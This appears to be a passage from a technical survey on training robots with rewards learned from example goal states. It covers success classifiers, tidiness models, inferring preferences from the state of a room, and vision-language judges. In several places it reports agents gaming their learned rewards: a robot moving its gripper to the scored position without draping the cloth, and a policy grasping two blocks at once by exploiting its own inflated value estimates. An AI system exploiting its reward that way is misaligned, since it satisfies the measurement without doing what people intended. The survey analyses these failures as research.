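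They tried the questions with and without VICE. Without it, both "yes" and "no" answers go into the classifier's training data. With it, only a "yes" changes anything, because every state the robot visits is already a negative example. The questions then serve to recover successes that VICE has labelled as failures, which is not why they were introduced. One recovered image can have a large effect. Suppose there are 80 success pictures and 6,200 stored states, and training draws equally from both. If the robot has reached a success once and the user confirms it, that image makes up 1/81 of the positives and 1/6,200 of the negatives, so the ideal discriminator output for it is about 0.99.

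The real-robot experiments used a Sawyer arm whose only input was an 84×84-pixel camera image, without its own joint angles. The user supplied 80 pictures of each finished task. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Practice time | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | about 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
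| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | about 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | about 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The user labelled less than half a percent of the states the robot visited. Ten trials is a small test, since a robot that succeeds only three times in four would get ten out of ten about 6% of the time. But the combination worked on all three tasks, which neither half did alone. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues ran each method five times, the combination also did best overall, starting from only ten pictures of the finished task.

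One of the two tasks directly relevant to vague instructions used a bookshelf with more than one empty slot, and the success pictures showed books in different slots. The trained robot usually chose the slot nearest to where it started. A method that aims for one goal picture would have gone to the same slot every time, so the classifier had learned something closer to a set of acceptable goals.

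For the cloth-draping task, Singh and colleagues also tried a programmed reward based on the distance between the gripper and its correct final position. The robot moved its gripper there in a straight line and didn't drape the cloth. A classifier that used images of the cloth avoided this failure, which is similar to that of the robot that clears the floor by heaping everything on the bed.

Someone must be available for hours to answer the questions. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation, and say that about 50 questions per task is still non-trivial. They also note that nothing learned on one task helps with the next.

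### Learning the chance of future success directly

VICE first learns a reward and then uses reinforcement learning to learn which actions lead to it. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combines these steps. Its method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a single classifier, C(s, a), to predict whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later.

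"Later" here means a moment chosen at random, where the present step has probability 1 − γ, the next step (1 − γ)γ, the one after that (1 − γ)γ², and so on. RCE estimates the probability that the task is in a solved state at that moment. It represents this probability as the classifier's odds, C / (1 − C), so an output of 0.4 means a probability of 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%.

The chance of future success depends on the present state and on the chance one step later:

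C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s) + γ · E [ C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. This has the same form as the equation behind most reinforcement learning, with (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s) in place of the reward. Nobody knows that term, but the examples can stand in for it. RCE minimises

L = (1 − γ) · E over examples [ −log C(s*, a) ] + E over stored steps [ −γw · log C(s, a) − log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

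with w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)). The examples s* push the classifier towards 1. Each stored step counts once as a failure and γw times as a success, so a step that leads somewhere promising is mostly excused from being a failure.

For instance, suppose the classifier outputs 0.4 for the next state, so w = 0.67. With γ = 0.99, γw is 0.66 and the target for the current state is 0.66 / 1.66, or 0.398. That is slightly lower than 0.4, as expected for a state one step further from the goal. Repeating this update carries information about success back from the finished task to the first movement. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest C.

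Eysenbach and colleagues proved that RCE converges when there are few enough states to list in a table. They tested it on seven simulated tasks with robot arms and hands, giving 200 success examples for each. RCE did better than VICE and every other method they tried. On some tasks, such as picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail, none of the other methods made any progress. These tasks used object positions, not camera images. With images, RCE learned to reach for objects of sizes not shown in the examples and to clear an object off a table, but it and the other methods struggled with harder tasks.

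RCE's predictions go out of date when the world changes, because its classifier predicts what will happen if a particular policy acts in a particular world. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback. Unlike AGILE, RCE learns no separate judgement of the goal that could help to train a new policy.

### What the examples leave undetermined

Eysenbach and colleagues also point out an ambiguity that affects all of these methods. Success examples show how often the user produced each kind of success, but not how often the user tried. By Bayes' rule,

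p(success | state) = p(state | success) · p(success) / p(state)

and the examples only provide the first factor. The denominator is how often the user was in that state at all, whether or not the task was complete. RCE fills it in with how often the robot was there, which amounts to assuming that the user and the robot have the same abilities.

They illustrate this with cleaning. A person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot spends more time near the bottom shelf and may hardly be able to reach the high one. Suppose 80% of the examples show the high shelf and 20% the low one, and the robot visits the low shelf four times as often as the high one. The method then rates the high shelf 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely to count as success, although the person would be happy with either.

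They also consider a cautious alternative, in which the policy must do well under the worst assumption about the user. It has to spread its time over many of the examples, so that it still succeeds if some of them are mislabelled. RCE seems to drift towards this behaviour anyway when it keeps collecting new data. In a small navigation test with two groups of goal states, it visited both groups instead of only the nearer one.

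This happens because a result becomes less rewarding as the agent produces it more often, which is also why AGILE's ideal agent moved its square from corner to corner. Eysenbach and colleagues regard this as a form of robustness. That is reasonable if the examples are unreliable, but if they are all sound, someone who wants the toys put away gains nothing from a robot that keeps changing shelves.

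### When examples mislead the search

An example of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long series of movements needed to load it. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* to explain why robots that learn only from such examples explore inefficiently.

They address this by also supplying examples of simpler tasks. For a robot arm, these are reaching an object, grasping it, lifting it and letting go. Each task has its own policy, and a scheduler switches between the policies during practice, so the arm might reach, grasp, lift and then attempt the main task. Every policy learns from all the resulting data. After training, only the policy for the main task is used.

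This greatly improved exploration but caused a new problem. The robot's estimates of future reward became too high in unfamiliar states, and the policy went to those states instead of the goal. In one task, the robot grasped two blocks at once instead of stacking them. In another, it nearly inserted the wrong block into a slot. The reward needed no classifier, since it was 1 for the example states and 0 for every state the robot visited. Even a perfect classifier would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because the policy was exploiting errors in its own predictions.

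Ablett and colleagues corrected this with a simple observation: no state can be worth more than one in which the task is already complete. Their method, VPACE, adds a penalty whenever an estimate Q breaks this rule:

penalty = λ · E [ max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)² ]

Q_max is the average estimated value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest possible return. If Q_max is 100 and the estimate for holding two blocks is 130, the penalty is proportional to 30², or 900. An estimate of 90 has no penalty. Changing λ from 10 to 1 or 100 did not affect performance.

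VPACE was more efficient than the other methods across 19 simulated tasks, with 200 examples for each task and each auxiliary task. On a real arm it used 50, and learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. Without the auxiliary tasks and the penalty, the same learning method learned neither. Collecting all the real examples took less than a minute. The robot read the object's position from a printed marker, so the examples weren't pictures. With ten examples, VPACE did much worse at inserting a block but still beat the other methods at unstacking and restacking blocks.

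Adding an expert's full demonstrations to the examples lowered the best performance on the two hardest tasks. Ablett and colleagues suspect that the robot then got as much reward for staying in the middle of a demonstration as for reaching its end. RCE also fails when its examples are full demonstrations. So examples of the finished task can be better training data than full demonstrations if the learning method treats every state in the data as a success.

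Their results disagree with those of Eysenbach and colleagues on one point. The earlier paper had found the simple 1-or-0 reward clearly inferior to RCE, but in the later experiments it almost always beat RCE, even without the penalty. RCE's rule already keeps the estimates within bounds, so overestimation can't explain why RCE did worse. The two groups used different code and partly different tasks, so it would be unwise to rank the methods based on either paper.

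VPACE also needs more than a picture of the result. Someone has to choose useful steps, such as grasping and lifting, and Ablett and colleagues wrote some of the sequences by hand. The sequences weren't strictly necessary, and the same few auxiliary tasks served many main tasks, but this extra input gives the robot hints about how to do the job as well as what to achieve.

### Success classifiers in current robot training

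Robot researchers have since returned to something close to the plain classifier, with much more human help. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a software package for training real robots. Users can program the reward, train a classifier on successes and failures, or use VICE to keep adding the robot's states as negative examples. Luo, Hu and colleagues tested the package on three tasks. They programmed the reward for inserting a part into a circuit board, and ordinary classifiers were enough for the other two tasks without VICE.

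In one of the two classifier tasks, the robot learned to press a cable into a clip in 31 minutes. In the other, it learned to move an object from one bin to another, while a second policy with its own reward learned to put the object back so that practice could continue without a person. Training both policies took 105 minutes. The robot started each task with 20 demonstrations and, after training, succeeded in all 100 test trials.

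Its successor, HIL-SERL, adds a person who watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which the journal *Science Robotics* published in 2025. For each task they follow these steps:

1. Steer the robot by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes.
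2. Train a classifier on these images. It usually reaches an accuracy above 95% on separate test data.
3. Collect extra images if the classifier makes false positives or false negatives.
4. Record 20–30 demonstrations of the task.
5. Let the robot practise with the classifier's yes-or-no answer as its reward, and correct it when necessary.

The robot learned to install computer memory, assemble parts of an IKEA shelf, fit a timing belt and flip an object in a pan. It succeeded in 100% of test trials on each of the 12 individual tasks, compared with an average of 49.7% when trained to copy the same amount of human data. Training took 1–2.5 hours, except for the timing belt, which took six.

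Comparing the 200 success images with the 80 that Singh and colleagues used is a little misleading, because all 1,200 images come from the equivalent of about ten ten-second runs, so many must be nearly identical. The classifier takes little human effort to train because a camera records hundreds of images while a person does the task a few times.

A fixed classifier failed every trial in 2019, but it probably works here because the person keeps the robot away from states the classifier has never encountered. The demonstrations start the robot near the right behaviour, and the corrections bring it back when it strays. The person also supplies realistic failures instead of random ones and can repair the classifier before practice begins. Neither paper tests this explanation, for example by removing the demonstrations and corrections to see whether the robot begins to exploit the classifier.

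Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against helping the robot by repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot then overestimates how well it is doing. The VPACE penalty corrects this type of error.

The same method was still in use in the autumn of 2026. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained a robot at NVIDIA on four insertion tasks, including fitting a power connector into a data-centre tray. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations, trained a classifier for each task, and gave a reward only when its output exceeded 0.85. This threshold is stricter than AGILE's 0.5, which makes false positives less likely but false negatives more likely. The robot succeeded in 98–100% of trials, compared with 85–100% for HIL-SERL, mainly because of a better system for controlling the arm's movements. The operator guided the arm by hand instead of with a remote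 control, and had to intervene far less often.

In *WoVR+* (2026), the policy practises in a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show. A small classifier checks the predicted images for success. To train the classifier, a person marks the moment of success in each recording. Images from then on are positive examples, while earlier images and all images from failed attempts are negatives. These human labels avoid AGILE's problem of marking successes as failures. But the classifier isn't updated during practice, and once it detects a success the reward stays on for the rest of the attempt, so a single false positive is enough to earn full reward.

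Most of these tasks have a clear definition of success. For example, two engineers would rarely disagree about whether a memory module is fully in its slot. The researchers use a classifier because it is hard to write a program that checks this from camera images, not because the instruction is vague. Their near-perfect success rates are good evidence that a classifier trained on a few minutes of images can replace a hand-written checker when people agree about what it should accept. They are much weaker evidence for tidying, where people may not agree.

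Each new task also needs a new classifier, and usually new demonstrations, whereas AGILE's reward model could judge 990 instructions. Pretrained judges such as *RoboReward* (2026) are meant to recover that generality by using one model for many tasks and robots.

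## Tidying from examples of tidy rooms, and what such examples leave out

Researchers have trained programs to tidy rooms and tables from examples of tidy ones. The results often look good, but they are harder to judge than those of an insertion task. The examples also leave out some of what the user cares about.

### Learning which way to move the furniture

*TarGF* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 756 tidy bedrooms, each with three to eight objects, from a collection of furnished 3D rooms. The network takes the position, size and type of every object in an untidy bedroom and outputs an arrow for each object, showing which direction to move it. TarGF is short for "target gradient field", the whole set of arrows.

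Nobody has to supply untidy rooms, because the training program makes its own. It takes a tidy room, shifts every object by a random amount, and trains the network to point back to where the objects were. If s is an object's tidy position, s̃ its shifted position and σ the typical size of a shift, the network should output

(s − s̃) / σ²

Suppose a chair belongs at (2.0, 1.0), in metres, the program moves it to (2.3, 0.9), and σ is 0.5. The correct output is (−0.3, 0.1) / 0.25 = (−1.2, 0.4). Several tidy rooms could have led to the same untidy one, so the network learns the average of the possible correct outputs. This average points in the direction that most quickly makes the room more typical of the examples.

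The harm from averaging depends on the size of the shifts. Suppose a chair can stand at either 0 or 4 metres along a wall, and is now at 1 metre. If σ is 1, the chair almost certainly came from 0, and the arrow points towards 0. If σ is 4, it could easily have come from either place, and the arrow points towards 1.75 metres, where the chair doesn't belong. Wu, Zhong and colleagues trained the network on many sizes of shift at once and used a small one for the bedrooms.

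The arrows also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. At each step, the program multiplies each object's movement by its arrow, component by component, and adds up the results. Moving the chair in the example 10 cm in the negative x direction gives a reward of 0.12, and moving it 10 cm the other way gives −0.12. The agent gets a signal from its first movement, whereas AGILE's agent gets none until the reward model accepts a state. The policy also starts by following the arrows, so it only has to learn corrections to them.

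In a simpler test, the agent had to arrange 21 balls into a circle or into clusters by colour, with 100,000 examples for each task. TarGF did well, while GAIL, RCE and another method based on classifying successes failed at most of the tasks. Wu, Zhong and colleagues attribute the failures to agents over-exploiting the learned reward. Like AGILE, their version of GAIL evaluated states without actions, but it lacked AGILE's filter for probable successes.

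For the balls, the TarGF researchers could program a score for how closely a result matched the goal. Human preferences are hard to program, so for the bedrooms they instead measured how far each room in a reference set was from the nearest room the agent had produced. TarGF's distance was almost half that of a method that first generated a complete layout and then moved the furniture to match it. A small distance shows that the agent's rooms resemble the reference rooms, but not necessarily that anyone would call them tidy.

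The task was also easier than real tidying. The furniture slid around by itself in a flat simulation, so no robot had to lift anything, and the program was given the identity of every object.

### Scoring how tidy a table looks

In *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a network to score a table's tidiness from 0 to 1, then searched for moves that would raise the score. They worked from camera images and used a real robot arm.

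To make the training data, the researchers arranged objects by hand in a simulator and recorded 413 templates, each a list of spatial relations, such as the fork being to the left of the plate and the knife to the right. A program varied the objects and spacing in each template to produce tidy scenes, then scattered the objects one at a time over four moves. Each tidy scene was labelled 1, and the scenes after the successive moves were labelled 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. This produced 224,225 labelled scenes of coffee tables, dining tables, office desks and bathrooms.

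The labels are easy to produce, but they reflect the number of moves rather than the amount of mess. Scenes contained two to nine objects. After four moves, a table with nine objects still has at least five in their proper places, but it gets the same label, 0, as a table with two objects that are both out of place.

To choose a move, the program searches through possible sequences of moves without touching the table. It cuts an object out of the camera image, pastes it somewhere else, and scores the resulting picture. A policy trained on the same data suggests which moves to try. Each new picture is worth

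0.7 × its tidiness score + 0.3 × z

where z is 1 if a simulated continuation from that picture ends with a tidy table, and 0 otherwise. A picture that scores 0.8 and leads to a tidy table is therefore worth 0.86. After many trials, the robot makes the first move that the search has explored most often, takes a new photograph and searches again.

To decide when a table counts as tidy, Kee and colleagues showed 17 people sequences of scenes and asked which ones were tidy. On average, people began to call a table tidy at a score of about 0.85, which became the threshold. On test images, 92.2% of the scenes above the threshold were fully tidy, but only 71.8% of the tidy scenes scored above it.

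The method succeeded in 88.5% of simulated trials and 17 of 20 trials on the real arm. However, the same scorer is used to guide the search and to measure success, so an untidy table that it wrongly scores as tidy would count as a success. As with the fixed classifiers for robots, good results on ordinary test images don't rule out such errors.

In a more independent test, Kee and colleagues asked the 17 people to adjust scenes on a screen until they were satisfied. People moved objects a total of 57 cm on average in scenes from the new method, compared with 65 cm and 88 cm for two earlier methods. The new method therefore came closest to what people wanted, although they still made quite a few changes. Some of the scenes were only partly tidied, which may have inflated these distances. People moved objects 60 cm in scenes from a version whose scorer was trained with only two labels, fully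 tidy or not, so the graded labels may not have added much.

The same people also rated scenes for tidiness from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose with the network's score, but varied more for tidier scenes. Kee and colleagues think this is because standards of tidiness are subjective. People seem to agree fairly well about what a messy scene looks like, but less about what a tidy one should look like.

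### One person's tidiness and everyone's

If people disagree about what is tidy, a developer can look for a common standard in examples from many people, or learn what one person wants. *My House, My Rules*, by Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), shows that looking for a common standard can work badly if it means averaging positions. They asked 75 people to arrange objects in simulated scenes, including a dining table and an office desk, and trained their method, NeatNet, on the arrangements of 67 of them. The other eight rated arrangements from several methods on a scale of 0 to 10, judging tidiness by their own standards.

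| Arrangement | Dining table | Office desk |
|---|---|---|
| Every object in its average position | 2.34 | 2.22 |
| Neat, but not adapted to the person | 6.98 | 7.82 |
| The person's own earlier arrangement | 8.60 | 9.18 |
| NeatNet | 9.12 | 8.90 |

NeatNet compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers and reconstructs each object's position from them. Because the list is short, it has to capture preferences that affect many objects at once. For the dining table, the lists for left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters, although the network was trained without handedness labels. NeatNet also corrects small imprecisions using what it has learned from other people, which may be why some people preferred its version to their own.

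Averaging where people put things works poorly for cutlery. Kapelyukh and Johns removed one object from a dining table and predicted where its owner had put it. The average position was 1.6 cm off for the plate, but 15.1 cm off for the fork and 13.5 cm off for the knife. Nearly everyone presumably puts the plate in the middle, while left- and right-handed people put the fork on opposite sides, so the average fork position ends up near the plate. NeatNet's errors were 1.2 cm for the fork and 1.4 cm for the knife.

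In another test, the methods had to arrange an abstract scene for someone after seeing how that person had arranged a different one. Average positions scored 2.17. Even a copy of one random person's arrangement did better, at 5.88, and NeatNet scored 9.65. With only eight raters, these scores are imprecise, but the differences are large.

A reward model trained on many people's examples can avoid this mistake. It can accept both left-handed and right-handed table settings and still reject a fork lying on the plate. But because its goal set includes everyone's arrangements, it also accepts a right-handed setting when the user is left-handed. To reject that setting for that user, the model needs some information about who is asking.

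*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a few sentences from the user to learn where things go. The user types where some objects belong, for example yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these placements as a rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies it to new objects. The robot then only has to use its camera to distinguish light clothes from dark ones, which is easier than recognising every garment.

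The researchers tested this on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things and two example placements for each place. The language model put 91.2% of new objects where the user wanted them. Without the user's examples, it had to rely on common sense and got 45.6% right, compared with roughly 30% for random guessing. Its choices were sensible but often didn't match the user's. The researchers deliberately included many different ways of sorting things, so real households might differ from common sense less than these scenarios do.

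The summary also helped. Accuracy was 78.5% when the model went straight from the examples to the new objects without a summary, and 97.5% when a person wrote the summary.

On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects. It located 92.5% of the objects, correctly categorised 95.5% of those, and put away 96.2% of the correctly categorised ones. The language model chose the right place every time, and multiplying the other three rates gives 85.0%, so all of the failures came from seeing or handling objects.

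Every object in a test had one correct destination, so Wu, Antonova and colleagues could count successes exactly. This kind of tidying is easy to check once a user's preferences are explicit. A few examples were enough because the language model already contained a great deal of information about clothes, toys and food, and about how people sort them. AGILE's reward model starts without this information, so it needs far more examples.

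### What the pictures don't show

Examples of tidy rooms don't show the robot what it must not damage. TarGF's arrows drove objects into each other because the examples contain no information about collisions. Wu, Zhong and colleagues added collision avoidance by hand, using a standard path planner for the balls and a penalty for each collision in the bedrooms. They also had to choose the size of the penalty relative to the reward for tidying, and used a weight of 0.2 for the bedrooms and 3 or 5 for the balls. Even with 756 tidy bedrooms as examples, they still had to program part of the reward.

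Pictures can help when the damage is visible. Suppose every example of a tidy room contains an intact vase, and the robot sometimes breaks the vase while practising. Adversarial training would then show the reward model broken vases only among the failures, and the model would learn to reject them. But if the curtains are open in every example, the model could learn to reject rooms with closed curtains in the same way, because the pictures don't show that the user cares about the vase and not the curtains.

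Listing everything that matters would take too long. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes chores as ways we want our house to differ from how it is now, and points out that most changes to it are bad. People seem to manage without a full list by noticing what others have put effort into. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of finding an elaborate house of cards in a room. Even if you had never seen one before, you would be careful not to knock it down, because somebody must have worked hard to build it.

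### An unbroken vase as evidence

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice has been living in a room for some time when a robot arrives. She asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, but it can see that the vase is intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

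An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it the more chances she has had to break it. Suppose she regularly crosses the room by one of three equally short routes, and one of them would knock over the vase. If she doesn't care, she takes each route a third of the time, so the vase has a 67% chance of surviving one crossing but only a (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, chance of surviving ten. If she does care, she always avoids the vase, so it survives. After ten crossings with the vase intact, a robot that started out thinking both possibilities equally likely should be 98% sure that she cares.

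The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for many features of the room at once. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, with weights θ. It also assumes that she acts fairly sensibly, so that she usually picks the best action when it is much better than the others and chooses almost at random when they are about equally good. Any set of weights then implies how likely she was to have followed each possible path through the past. The probability of the room the robot finds, s₀, is the sum over all the pasts that could have led to it:

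p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

RLSP looks for the weights that maximize this probability. It starts with a guess and works out, for each possible past, how to change the weights to make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting a past more heavily if it is more probable under the current guess, and repeats the process. In a small grid, a standard technique called dynamic programming can compute the average without listing every past.

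Features that would look the same whatever Alice wanted provide little evidence of her preferences. An ordinary carpet looks no different after she has walked on it, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether she minds people walking there. By contrast, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that is still pristine even though it is on a route to the goal. People must have been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too. The method can separate the vase from the curtains by taking into account how the room would have looked if nobody had cared.

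### What the robot inferred in small grid worlds

To use what it has inferred, the robot adds Alice's estimated reward to the reward for its task:

final reward = Alice's reward + λ · task reward

Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. One robot followed only the task reward. Another was also penalized for changing any feature of the room, and the third was penalized for making states harder to reach, which discourages irreversible changes. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice would have wanted.

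| Situation | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for losing options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fragile toy train that moves by itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, but no stated task | No | No | No | Yes |
| A train that needs a battery, as stated in the task | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
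| A train that needs a battery, not stated in the task | No | No | No | Yes |
| A vase that Alice never went near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The toy train example shows why the robot needs a model of how the world works. A robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP ignored the train's position, which changes no matter what Alice does, but inferred that she wanted the train intact.

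The batteries show why a general rule against side effects isn't enough. Putting a battery in the train uses the battery up for good, so both penalties discouraged the robot from doing it. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run from the fact that one battery was gone and the train was still running. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the room would have looked much the same if she had wanted to get rid of one.

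RLSP failed in the last situation because the vase was nowhere near Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was not evidence that she did. Surprisingly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then considered pasts in which the vase had been in her way, and it avoided breaking the vase.

These experiments depend on strong assumptions. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the worlds were small enough for the calculations to include every possible state. The researchers also chose the features by hand. Because "number of broken vases" was one of those features, the robot only had to infer whether Alice cared about broken vases. In a real room, it would also have to recognise that broken vases might matter to her, and recognising what could matter is a large part of the problem.

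The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could have served many purposes. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what not to do, but it underestimates what she wants done. For example, someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps would not seem very interested in apples.

Tidying is a further problem because RLSP tends to favour the room as it is. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. From the room alone, a robot could hardly infer how clean he would like it to be, and might even conclude that he likes the mess. The task reward has to outweigh that inferred preference without also outweighing the preference for keeping the vase intact, and a single number,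 λ, controls both. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's own current task from the general conditions she cares about, or having the robot ask her when the two rewards conflict.

Example goal states could supply what RLSP lacks here. The robot could learn what Bob's room should look like from a reward model trained on pictures of tidy rooms, and infer what not to break on the way from the current state of the room. Neither paper tries this combination. For the final rewards in the grid worlds, the researchers wrote the task reward themselves.

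### Simulating the past in larger worlds

Outside small grids, nobody can calculate with every possible past. Lindner and colleagues instead trained networks to run time backwards. Given a state, one network guesses the action that led to it, and another guesses the state before that. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, repeats three steps:

1. Start from the observed state and simulate backwards to produce a plausible past.
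2. Start from the beginning of that past and simulate forwards, using a policy trained on the current estimate of the person's reward.
3. Raise the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulation than in the forward one, and lower it for those that are less common.

Suppose the current reward estimate wrongly implies that the person wants the vase broken. The backward simulation starts from an intact vase, so the vase is intact throughout, but it gets broken in the forward simulation. The update therefore raises the reward for an intact vase.

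Deep RLSP doesn't need hand-written features, but it can't learn features from the observed state alone. An unconstrained network could explain a single state by rewarding only that exact state. Lindner and colleagues therefore had a separate network learn the features first, by compressing and reconstructing states from other data, usually collected through random movement. These features capture how states differ but not which differences people care about. In the grid worlds, they had to go back to the hand-written features because a door was just a location with nothing to distinguish it.

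Deep RLSP was tested on simulated robots, using states from a trained policy rather than from a room people had lived in. Given ten states from a robot running backwards, it achieved a return of 7,917, compared with 13,361 for a policy trained on the true reward. But a much simpler method, which just rewarded similarity to the average of the ten states, achieved 12,829. For running, the goal can apparently be inferred from the body's position and speed, without reasoning about the past.

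The past mattered more for other skills. The simple method failed to keep a pendulum upright, with a return of 3 out of 1,000, while Deep RLSP achieved 335. GAIL, which also received actions, achieved 1,000. From a single state of the running robot balanced on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, although it sometimes fell over. The simple method's policy didn't resemble the skill at all.

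So the method works to some extent in larger worlds, but these experiments taught skills and didn't test whether a robot would avoid damage. The backward networks were also hard to train, and the simulations had to stay within ten steps because their errors accumulated. That is much too short for an intact vase to become good evidence. Lindner and colleagues add that many people shape real surroundings, whereas their method assumes one person. In a shared flat, a tidy kitchen and a messy living room may reflect two people's preferences, or a compromise that neither likes.

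### Writing the conditions down after all

A large team led from Stanford took the opposite approach and wrote a goal condition for each of 1,000 everyday activities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, began by asking 1,461 people which activities they would like a robot to do for them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor was among the most popular, and playing games among the least. Non-experts then defined the activities in a formal language based on logic. For an activity in which the robot collects rubbish, the condition might look like this in simplified form:

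```
for every bottle b:  inside(b, trash_bin)
for every cup c:     inside(c, trash_bin)
```

A simulator can check such a condition exactly. The program accepts any arrangement of bottles in the bin and needs no examples. There is no learned reward model to exploit, and anyone who disagrees with the definition can read and change it.

This takes a lot of work. For each activity, paid workers collected five how-to articles. Software extracted the nouns, and people removed those that weren't physical objects and matched the rest to dictionary meanings, which produced a list of 2,964 kinds of object. People and a language model then recorded the properties of each kind, such as whether it can be cooked or sliced, and people added details such as the temperature at which an apple counts as cooked. The team also needed more than 9,000 3D models and a simulator that could handle liquids and cloth,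 because over half of the activities couldn't have been simulated otherwise.

The language also limited which activities Li and colleagues could include. They left out setting up a nativity scene because it requires a finer arrangement of objects than the language can describe. Arranging flowers, one of Bahdanau and colleagues' example chores, would presumably have the same problem. Li and colleagues also excluded activities that need senses other than sight, such as sweetening food, and activities that involve other people or live animals.

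Whoever writes the condition decides what the instruction means. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), the earlier version with 100 activities, lists as a basic difficulty that the definition of an activity can differ by time, place or person. A written definition can reflect one person's rules, as TidyBot's summaries do, but someone has to write a new one for each person who disagrees.

A task can be hard to learn even when its goal can be checked. Li and colleagues trained agents on three of the activities, rewarding them only for success. Agents that controlled the robot's joints directly from camera images never succeeded. Agents that could choose from ready-made actions, such as picking up an object or going to a place, and could remember their last few observations, succeeded 55–88% of the time. Those tests used simplified grasping. With realistic grasping, similar agents without the memory never succeeded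 at any of the three activities. Checking the goal also requires the simulator's record of where everything is, which a real robot wouldn't have.

The conditions also don't cover damage unless somebody includes it. Li and colleagues measure how far the robot displaces objects separately from success. While collecting rubbish, the agents with ready-made actions displaced objects by a total of 11–12 metres on average. Some of that distance presumably came from moving the rubbish itself, but a robot that knocked books off a shelf on its way to the bin would still have met the condition above.

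## Judging success with pretrained vision-language models

AGILE's reward model started with random weights, so it had to learn even what a circle is from its examples. A vision-language model has already learned from a huge collection of images and text, so it can answer written questions about new pictures, such as whether the mug is on the coaster. A reward model built on one, often called a judge, can score many different tasks, including tasks for which nobody has collected examples.

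### From captions to questions

The first judges of this kind used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a sentence. The reward for state s under instruction c is

r(s, c) = E_image(s) · E_text(c)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so the reward is high when the instruction would make a good caption for the picture.

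*Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) found that this works for simple goals. With the text "inverted pendulum", the reward rose as a simulated pendulum swung upright. With "yellow object close to a blue object", the reward rose as the objects came together but dropped for the picture in which they were closest. CLIP is good at recognising which objects are in a picture but poor at recognising how they are arranged, and whether a room is tidy depends mostly on how things are arranged.

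They fixed this by using CLIP only to locate the objects. Hand-written rules then turned the locations into captions, and a new model learned from the captioned pictures. For example, object 1 was "on top of" object 2 if

|x₁ − x₂| < ε₁ and y₂ < y₁ < y₂ + ε₂

In three simulated tasks (pushing, stacking and placing), the resulting reward worked as well as one computed from the objects' true positions. It also matched a VICE classifier, which was given pictures of the finished task. But pretraining only helped identify the objects, and someone still had to define relations such as "above" by hand, as Bahdanau and colleagues did for GridLU.

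In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du and colleagues judged success by asking a model a question instead of measuring similarity. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, on human labels to answer whether a video showed the robot completing its task. Many later judges work similarly, and one of the main ways they differ is where their examples of failure come from.

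### Making failures out of successes

Robotics laboratories have published a huge number of recordings, including the roughly one million demonstrations from 22 types of robot in Open X-Embodiment, but most of them show successes. Training a judge also requires examples of failure. AGILE got these from its agent, but a judge meant for every robot has no particular agent to take them from.

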